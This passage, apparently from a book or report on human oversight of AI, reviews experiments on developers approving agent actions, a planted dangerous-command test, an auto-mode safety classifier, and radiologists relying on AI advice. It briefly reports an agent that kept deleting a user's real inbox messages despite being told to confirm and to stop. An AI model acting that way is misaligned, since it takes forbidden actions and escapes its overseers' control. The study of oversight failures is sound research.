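In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the compulsory checks. But in 23 tasks they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In 40 tasks they examined a risk connected with the requirements, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They misread that evidence in five cases, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. This differs from the usual picture of automation bias, because most participants did look for evidence of their own, though often through checks that the faulty code would pass anyway.

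Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. They spent 62% of their time on the successful tasks not typing, compared with 43% on the others, which fits with stopping to read and think. An employer who measured oversight by counting clicks and messages could therefore misjudge it. Success rates rose with Python skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

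Participants recognised the defect in 54% of tasks in the second round, up from 31% in the first, although they were no more likely to do extra checks. Between the rounds, the researchers had shown them how their solutions had really performed. One participant, who had expected to do well on all three tasks, then suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly. The improvement is encouraging, but it may have come from this feedback, which developers seldom receive at work, or just from more practice.

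Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants fixed a hidden defect 12 times out of 24 (50%) when it came in the task right after a visible failure, but only once in 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. They call the result suggestive, which seems right. It might mean that a failure makes people vigilant and a single correct task makes them relax again, but the 11 tasks came from only six people, and one more fix would have doubled the rate to 18%. Even if the 11 tasks were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from less than 1% to about 41%. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, though such an adjustment can't be very reliable with so few tasks. Overall, participants fixed hidden defects about as often after a visible failure as before one.

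The experiment is good evidence that people can check an agent's work, miss a serious mistake and feel sure that they haven't, but it is much weaker evidence about how often this happens. Participants fixed the defect in the refund task 75% of the time and the one in a timetable task 8% of the time, so a different choice of six defects could have produced a very different average. The participants were also young, mostly of intermediate skill and working on short exercises that nobody would use. One said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked important work more.

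### A dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic tested approval prompts on a much larger group. In the experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent in an environment built for the study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (The command never ran, whatever the tester decided.)

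Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and its success did not depend on session length.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six of the 116 that the classifier missed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those that it blocked, perhaps because the missed commands were less obviously dangerous.

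Anthropic then made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, starting on 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The classifier allows routine actions and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval.

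Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because an agent that rarely stops to ask is more useful to customers. In the announcement, it also promotes auto mode as a way to get more done, reporting that business users who adopted it produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he notes that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader security claims.

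The artificial setting makes the 13.6% figure hard to apply elsewhere. None of the testers' own files were at risk, so they had less reason to care than a developer who sees a command that would delete her work. But people who know they are being evaluated might take more care than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% may also have more than one cause. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt. Unless the choice was random, the testers who had answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

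Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

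The classifier's performance depends on the test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering article, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backward for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

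Perhaps for that reason, the August announcement still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic's experiment casts some doubt on this advice, since the testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session. The advice makes sense if people are far more attentive when they check a few important changes than when they click through dozens of routine prompts, but the experiment did not test this.

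People did much better in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven and allowed 94% of the necessary ones, so they could clearly tell the two kinds apart.

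Several differences could explain the gap between 60% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described in plain language what would happen, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third concerned something the user hadn't requested. Some of these unrequested actions were more objectionable than others. An unnecessary call to the airport was approved by 88%, but a public post announcing that the user was travelling was approved by only 21%.

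Yan's results suggest that fatigue isn't the only cause of careless approval, because people who saw fewer prompts were not more careful with them. Another 35 participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but when a prompt concerned an action that the user hadn't requested, this group approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among those who judged every action. The comparison is rough, because the "never" rules had already blocked some actions and Yan recruited some of this group later.

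### What an approval rate can show

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex, but the rate alone can't show that. The table compares four imaginary reviewers who each see the same 1,000 prompts, one of which is dangerous.

| Reviewer | Safe prompts approved (of 999) | The dangerous prompt | Approval rate |
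|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 999 | Rejected | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 999 | Approved | 100% |
| Fussy and alert | 970 | Rejected | 97.0% |
| Fussy and inattentive | 969 | Approved | 97.0% |

The perfect reviewer has a higher approval rate than Anthropic's users. The two fussy reviewers have the same rate, although only one catches the danger. In the notation used earlier, the approval rate is (1 − *b*)*T* + *bF*, where *b* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, and *T* and *F* are the shares of safe and dangerous prompts the reviewer approves. When *b* is one in 1,000, a reviewer who goes from catching every dangerous command to catching none raises their approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

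Nobody knows the value of *b*, which will differ between users. As a rough guide, only 0.8% of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its business customers appeared irreversible, and most irreversible actions, such as sending an email, are not dangerous. If dangerous prompts are about this rare, most of the 3% that users reject must be safe. Users may reject these because they want something else done or have misunderstood the command.

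The planted command is much better evidence because the researchers knew the right answer, so the experiment measures *F* directly. It was 86.4% overall and about 95% after 50 prompts. If the testers approved safe prompts as often as real users approve prompts in general, *T* was about 97%. An approval would then be 1.12 times as likely for a safe command as for a dangerous one, and only 1.02 times as likely after 50 prompts. An approval that late gives almost no information about whether the command is safe, which is verification collapse. This is only an estimate because it combines data from two groups of people, but the conclusion would hold even if the testers approved every safe prompt, since the ratio after 50 prompts would still be only 1.05.

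### Does attention move or disappear?

People who stop reading approval prompts may be supervising in some other way. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. It would make sense to concentrate on plans, because there are fewer of them, they are in ordinary language, and a bad one can waste the whole session.

But the 39% figure has the same weakness as the 97% one. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a different one, so the rate may mainly reflect how often the first plan isn't what the user had in mind. To find out whether users notice bad plans, researchers would have to give them some deliberately flawed ones.

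Experienced users seem to supervise differently from new ones. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between the user's message and when it stops.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble.

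The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of turns. Most turns may need no intervention, so neither this figure nor the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% proves that users are neglectful or vigilant. Anthropic classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone.

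Longer turns also give people more opportunities to interrupt. Anthropic's later study of 400,000 sessions found that an instruction from a novice led to about five actions, and an instruction from an expert led to about 12. If new users behave like those novices and experienced users like those experts, new users interrupt about once per 100 actions and experienced users about once per 133. By that measure, people supervise slightly less closely as they gain experience. The comparison is speculative, because "expert" in the later study meant someone who knew the subject of the task, not someone who had used Claude Code for a long time.

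Anthropic mentions other explanations too. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and the default approval prompts at the time pushed new users towards step-by-step supervision. The company also warns that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it before release. In fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, the same change of habits might be slower or take a different form.

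Some of the February data suggest that people are less involved when the work is harder. On the simplest tasks that Anthropic's business customers gave to agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions, compared with 67% on the most complex. Claude Code partly compensates by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. This helps only when the agent detects its own uncertainty, so it does not prevent confident mistakes.

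For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission prompts. About 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading every prompt defeats the purpose of working faster, since "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 69% that they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary.

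People who give such answers are probably less careful than they say. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were also confident, and most of Anthropic's testers approved the kind of command that practitioners say they check most carefully. Anthropic's usage records show that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off.

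The survey by Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who approve actions casually shift their attention to other checks. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, which was not a significant difference. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more casually, and they used no more safeguards than others. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't.

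In the survey, developers who inspect "diffs", the line-by-line records of what an agent has changed, were more careful with several risky kinds of action, such as commands that delete data or requests to read passwords. They may just be more careful people, since the survey can't establish what causes what. It also relies on people's descriptions of their own habits.

Both readings have some support, but for different kinds of mistake. In the same survey, 65% of developers said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it is about to run a risky command. Some of that difference must be because risky commands are rare, but it also fits with the high rejection rate for plans. People seem to monitor the direction of the work. For ordinary programming mistakes, this may be a reasonable use of their time, because they can usually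 restore an earlier version of the code.

This approach offers little protection against actions that cause immediate damage. A command that deletes a database or exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished code, so even a careful review at the end may not reveal it. Interrupting the agent may also be too late. Yan recounts the case of a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. The approval prompt may therefore be a person's last chance to prevent such harm, and the planted-command experiment suggests that people who have already approved dozens of prompts will usually miss that chance.

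## Distrust and the rejection of correct AI advice

Most people in the experiments so far accepted too much of the AI's work. Overseers can also lose by rejecting correct work, and this loss is easy to overlook because people rarely find out whether a rejected answer was right.

### Discounting, rejection and refusal

Distrust comes in degrees. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, sees an AI system's estimate of 80%, and raises hers only to 30%. She has discounted the advice. If she must choose between treating and not treating, she might overrule the AI on this patient and follow it on the next, which is case-by-case rejection. She might also stop using the tool altogether. This is refusal, the only one of the three that amounts to wholesale distrust.

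Any of these can be sensible:

| Degree of distrust | Justified when | A mistake when |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | The advice adds little to what the person already knows | The person moves less than the AI's record warrants |
| Case-by-case rejection | The person has better evidence about this case | The AI is usually right in disagreements of this kind |
| Refusal | Decisions are no better with the tool, or the gain isn't worth the cost | Decisions would be clearly better with the tool |

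Scepticism can be justified, as it was with software that looks for bleeding on brain scans. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, 2026) reports that the software missed more bleeds and raised more false alarms than trainee radiologists did in the emergency department of a university hospital. The trainees would have been right to give it little weight. *Trust Calibration, False-Alarm Burden, and Self-Reported Vigilance Behaviors Among Radiologists* (Del Gaizo, 2026) reports that users of a similar tool in a national network faced many false alarms and trusted it only under certain conditions.

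Such caution can be reasonable even with a good tool. Suppose 20 scans in 1,000 show a bleed, and the software flags 90% of those and 5% of the scans without one. It raises 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so a radiologist who doubts a given alarm is usually right, but she would still be wrong to dismiss it without looking at the scan.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 paper of that name by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Participants made forecasts, such as predicting how well business students would do from their application data. Some first watched a statistical model make forecasts and saw how accurate they were. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even though it had generally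 done better than the humans. They had seen it make mistakes, and they seemed to judge those mistakes more harshly than a person's.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). Their participants estimated things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their estimates. Everyone got the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Those who thought it came from an algorithm moved further towards it. With the photographs, though, even they moved less than halfway from their first estimate to the advice on average, so people who prefer an algorithm's advice to a human's may still discount it.

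The experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Logg's participants did not see the algorithm make mistakes before they used its advice. They also compared its judgment with other people's, whereas most of Dietvorst's participants compared it with their own, and people tend to favour their own judgment over anyone else's. When Logg and colleagues made people choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. National security professionals also gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

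Later experiments with professionals fit neither label well. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports that novices in a hiring task did slightly better with advice from a human than from an AI, but this apparent aversion disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences between participants. The researchers suggest that people may rely less on algorithms when a task is more subjective. The evidence that early mistakes put people off is also mixed. In the greenhouse gas experiment described earlier, people who saw three wrong figures at the start treated the later ones much as everyone else did.

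### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Experiments that compare labels show whether people prefer one adviser to another, but not whether they give either enough weight. Agarwal and colleagues measured this directly by having 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's healthcare system. In some rounds the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and in others they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, an academic system called CheXpert, estimates the probability of various conditions from the X-ray alone. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

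Radiologists differ greatly in skill, so each one worked both with and without the AI. In the largest group, 159 radiologists read a different set of 15 patients under each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it. In the two smaller groups, the researchers could see how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion of the same patient.

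Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured the accuracy of answers by their agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The main results cover two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet giving them its predictions did not significantly improve their average accuracy. Giving them the clinical history did, reducing their average distance from the panel's verdict by 4.0%. Seeing the AI's predictions still influenced the radiologists, shrinking the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate and only 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice.

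To estimate how much weight the radiologists gave the AI, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model in which a radiologist's final odds that a condition is present are:

*k*<sup>*b*</sup> × (own odds)<sup>*d*</sup>

Here *k* is the strength of the AI's evidence that the condition is present, measured like the strength of the clues discussed earlier. If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, an ideal reasoner would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. In the version that fitted the data best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88.

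Suppose a radiologist's own odds that a patient has a condition are 1 to 4 (a 20% chance), and the AI's prediction has a *k* of 8. If their evidence is independent, her odds should rise to 2 to 1, or 67%. With the estimated weights, they rise only to about 0.5 to 1, or 34%, so she would still think the condition unlikely.

### Why accuracy did not improve on average

Discounting can't explain the whole result. Someone who gives good advice too little weight still gains from it, though less than they could. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if this is a person's only error, then whenever the advice changes their decision, they choose what an ideal reasoner would. But the radiologists did worse with the AI on some kinds of cases. Its predictions helped when they gave a condition a very low probability, and did harm when they fell in the middle of the scale. They also helped radiologists who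 had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

In the best-fitting model, the harm comes from a separate mistake, which the researchers call signal dependence neglect. The radiologists behaved as if all of the AI's evidence were new, but they had already used part of it because they and the AI look at the same X-ray.

This can move someone's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a shadow on the image makes a radiologist think this patient has a 50% chance of it. The AI says 30%. If the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow but gives it less weight than she did, her estimate should fall. But if she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate, to 59% with the weights above, because 30% is three times the usual rate. This is the same mistake as counting two reviewers as independent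 when they share most of their errors.

Agarwal and colleagues used their model to sort the readings by how the AI's prediction should have affected the radiologists. In 25% of readings, the radiologists should have benefited, and their average error fell by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 22%, the model predicted that they would move in the wrong direction, and their error rose by 0.042. In the other 52%, it predicted that they would move in the right direction but possibly too far, and their error rose by 0.032. Weighted by each group's share of the readings, these changes nearly cancel out. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, so it deserves less confidence than the comparison of accuracy with and without the AI.

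The average was flat, but 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists improved. According to a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, the people who gained most had a more realistic idea of their own accuracy.

### Giving each case to a person or to the AI

Given how radiologists used the AI's predictions, Agarwal and colleagues recommend generally assigning each case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. When the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist who could see its prediction. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists tended to do better without seeing it. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they were shown the predictions. If they had combined the predictions well with their own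 evidence, the best policy would have been to let the AI decide the easy cases and show radiologists its predictions on the rest.

The researchers therefore calculated whether each case should go to the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist with the AI, based on the AI's prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and varied the cost assigned to a missed condition. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take up to 51% of the cases, most of them without the AI. The division that minimises harmful errors would also save $4.90 per case compared with having radiologists read them all.

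As in the earlier example of accepting all bug fixes and refusing all redesigns, the hospital would defer entirely to the AI on one class of cases and ignore it on another. Nobody would check the AI's decisions in the first class, so the arrangement would depend on the record that justified it, and someone would have to keep measuring that record.

The recommendation that people and AI work apart is not a general rule. It follows from errors that training might correct, and Agarwal and colleagues doubt that it necessarily extends to generative AI. CheXpert also dates from 2019, and a more accurate system would probably take over more of the cases. A system that used evidence radiologists don't have would make overlap less of a problem.

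### Prostate scans

People might rely on an AI more if they knew how its performance compared with their own. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight radiologists who looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans. Biopsies had established whether each patient had cancer, so the scoring is more reliable than in the X-ray experiment.

In the first part, each radiologist diagnosed 75 patients, then saw the AI's diagnosis and could change their own. Their accuracy was 63.2% before seeing the AI's diagnosis and 66.2% after, while the AI's own accuracy was 69.3%. The radiologists disagreed with the AI in about 23 of the 75 cases and changed their diagnosis in only 20.4% of those. When they overruled it, they were right 44.4% of the time.

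They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, however. The averages imply that they switched to the AI's answer in about 25% of the disagreements where it was right and 13% of those where it was wrong. Overruling the AI was only slightly worse than tossing a coin. If they had always followed it, they would have gained about three percentage points.

At least a month later, Chen and colleagues showed the radiologists their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy and how often their changes had been right. The radiologists had to answer a question to make sure they had read the figures. They then diagnosed 100 patients, this time with the AI's verdict on screen from the start. They agreed with it slightly more often, but were right in 69.6% of cases, while the AI was right in 76.0%. When they overruled it, they were right only 35.3% of the time. On the 50 patients who appeared in both parts,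 their accuracy with the AI did not change significantly (65.7% before the feedback and 64.7% after it).

The feedback may have been too general to help, because knowing that the AI is more accurate overall doesn't tell a radiologist which of her disagreements with it to give up. The researchers also changed two things at once, so it's unclear whether the feedback or the earlier display caused the small rise in agreement. The experiment had only eight participants, so it is better evidence that under-reliance can persist after feedback than that it usually does.

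The radiologists had knowledge that the AI lacked. In the first part, a majority vote of all eight, after each had seen the AI's verdict, was right in 73.3% of cases, more often than the AI. In the second part, the vote was right in 75.0% of cases, slightly less often than the AI, so this advantage may not be dependable.

### Does under-reliance do more harm?

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct comparison of the two errors. In the study, 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees looked for bleeding on 50 head scans in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus marks on the image. Rejecting correct advice lowered diagnostic performance more than accepting incorrect advice did. Participants rejected correct advice less often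 when the image was marked, particularly on the harder scans that showed a bleed. The study came out as a preprint and does not seem to have appeared in a journal since.

"Harm" in the title means lost diagnostic performance, not injury to patients. Whether under-reliance or over-reliance lowers performance more depends heavily on how accurate the AI is. Suppose it is right on 45 of 50 scans. A doctor who rejects a fifth of its correct advice makes nine mistakes, while one who accepts all of its incorrect advice makes five. If the AI were right on only 25 scans, the first doctor would make five mistakes and the second would make 25. A finding that under-reliance does more harm may therefore reflect the AI's accuracy as much as the doctors' behavior.

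Gaube and colleagues also found that people relied too little on the AI when they were very uncertain. This is surprising, because people who don't know the answer have the most to gain from advice. The participants averaged 28.5 years old and included many non-specialists, who may have been unsure both how to read the scan and whether to believe the AI.

### What refusal could cost

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, gives some idea of what is lost when people refuse a useful tool altogether. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening, in which the AI determined whether one or two radiologists read it and marked suspicious areas for them.

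| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44.2% without significantly increasing false alarms. The other figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that screening missed and that are found between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last round.

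On these figures, a programme that refused the tool would find about 140 fewer cancers for every 100,000 women and need about 79% more reading. The benefit to the women is less certain, because the difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI support was not appreciably worse on this measure, and it did.

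Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Since the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, most of the extra ones would probably not have come to light during the follow-up. A later screening might have caught some of them, in which case the AI brought treatment forward, while others might never have caused trouble. The higher sensitivity is ambiguous in the same way, because it counts every cancer found at screening as a success. But sensitivity rose for invasive cancers rather than for those still confined to where they began, which is some reason to think the extra findings mattered.

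Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that the trial was also limited to one make of mammography machine, one AI product and one round of screening. A health service with different equipment could reasonably want its own evidence. England began a trial in November 2026 that should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Waiting for such results is scepticism rather than aversion, as long as they could change the decision. The delay may still do harm if the tool turns out to work.

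### Too much and too little reliance at once

A person can over-rely and under-rely on an AI in the same set of cases. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and an overseer follows it 70% of the time, regardless of whether it is right. She rejects 24 correct answers and accepts 14 wrong ones. Urging her to trust the AI more would lead her to reject fewer correct answers but accept more wrong ones. To reduce both errors, she needs a way to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

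*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study with mammograms, found results close to this pattern. Radiologists diagnosed correctly 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct, and incorrectly 72% of the time when it was incorrect. Their errors tended to match the AI's in size and direction. If all these incorrect diagnoses came from following the AI, the radiologists accepted 78% of its correct suggestions and 72% of its incorrect ones, which would be close to verification collapse. The true gap between the two acceptance rates is probably wider, because the radiologists may have made some of the errors independently.

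People's opinions of an AI can also differ from how they use its advice. In *Do as AI say*, physicians read chest X-rays with diagnostic advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human. They often failed to dismiss wrong advice under either label. Yet the follow-up *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* points out that the specialists among them rated the advice as lower in quality when it had the AI label. The Greek teachers described earlier likewise rated the AI as less able than a colleague but deferred to it more when its marks were harsh.

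People may follow advice they rate poorly because giving a low rating takes no effort, whereas rejecting the advice means finding a better answer. A doctor who sees a diagnosis may also look for features that fit it, even if she has a low opinion of its source. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, few of the X-ray readers criticised the AI, but most gave it too little weight.

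### Is there evidence of wholesale distrust?

Dietvorst's experiments come closest to showing wholesale distrust, because participants who chose a human gave up the model's help on every forecast that counted towards their pay. But the experimenters made participants use the model for all of these forecasts or none, even if they would have preferred to use it for half.

In the medical experiments, people discounted the AI's advice or rejected some of it, but no group ignored it entirely. The X-ray readers gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and the prostate radiologists deferred to the AI in a fifth of disagreements. A few individuals may have ignored the AI completely, but group averages would hide this.

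These experiments are also poorly suited to finding wholesale distrust. People who want nothing to do with AI are unlikely to volunteer, and those who take part see its advice whether they want it or not. Clearer cases of outright refusal come from organisations, which can ban AI-written work or close the channel it arrives through.

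## How institutions respond to work they cannot check

Someone working alone who can't check an AI's output has to accept it, refuse it or look for indirect evidence about it. A court, journal or government can also make rules that require a person to review the work, limit how much can be submitted, or punish anyone who submits something false. Some of these rules restore a check that could expose mistakes. Others move the checking to someone else or leave only a formality, such as a signature from a person who couldn't tell whether the work was right.

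### Requiring a human check

The EU's AI Act splits the duty of overseeing a high-risk AI system between its supplier and the organisation that uses it. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. *Article 14*, the Act's main oversight rule, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Suppliers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

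Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

Neither set of duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Both dates are later than those in the original law. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes part of the difficulty to late technical standards, which are supposed to set out how suppliers can comply. By October 2026 the standards bodies had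 missed two deadlines and published one harmonised standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only gave the EU more time.

The two articles list what overseers must be able to do, but not how many mistakes they must catch. A hospital could apparently comply by providing a trained radiologist, an override button and a warning about automation bias, without ever measuring the radiologist's false acceptance rate. The warning may not achieve much, since telling students to verify every instruction made no significant difference in the follow-up to Skitka's flight experiment. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the awareness duty is hard to enforce, and that a focus on suppliers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias.

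The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although police and border authorities can be exempt. As with the two AI reviewers described earlier, the second person adds little if both mistake the same resemblance for a match.

Requiring a human check helps only to the extent that the reviewer can find mistakes. A police officer who doubts a face match can ask the person for identification, which could show that the match is wrong. Someone reviewing a score that predicts a person's risk of committing a crime has no comparable evidence to ask for, so the required check becomes a formality.

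### Green's objection

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials may overrule it, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green argues that nearly all the evidence is against this. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant, and so detain more people.

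The larger complaint is that these policies make bad systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have passed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

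Human oversight also gives the people who chose the system someone else to blame. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the three companies behind the technology blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they weren't the ones who decided to buy the system.

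Even weak oversight can make a system worth using, so Green goes too far in concluding that officials should improve or stop using an algorithm if they don't trust it without frequent human corrections. In the earlier example, 90% of the work is good and a bad item does ten times as much harm as a good one does good. If the benefit of a good item counts as 1, accepting everything loses 0.10 per item. An overseer who accepts 95% of the good work and 60% of the bad turns that loss into a gain of about 0.26. With acceptance rates of 97% and 86%, roughly those estimated for the people who tested Claude Code's approval prompts, the gain shrinks to 0.01.

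An agency can't tell which of these situations it is in unless somebody measures the rates, and this is the strongest part of Green's case. Under his alternative, "institutional oversight", an agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could not start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved this justification. This would restore a real check wherever researchers can establish which outputs were bad, but Green has no results from an agency that has adopted the proposal.

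### Building distrust into institutions

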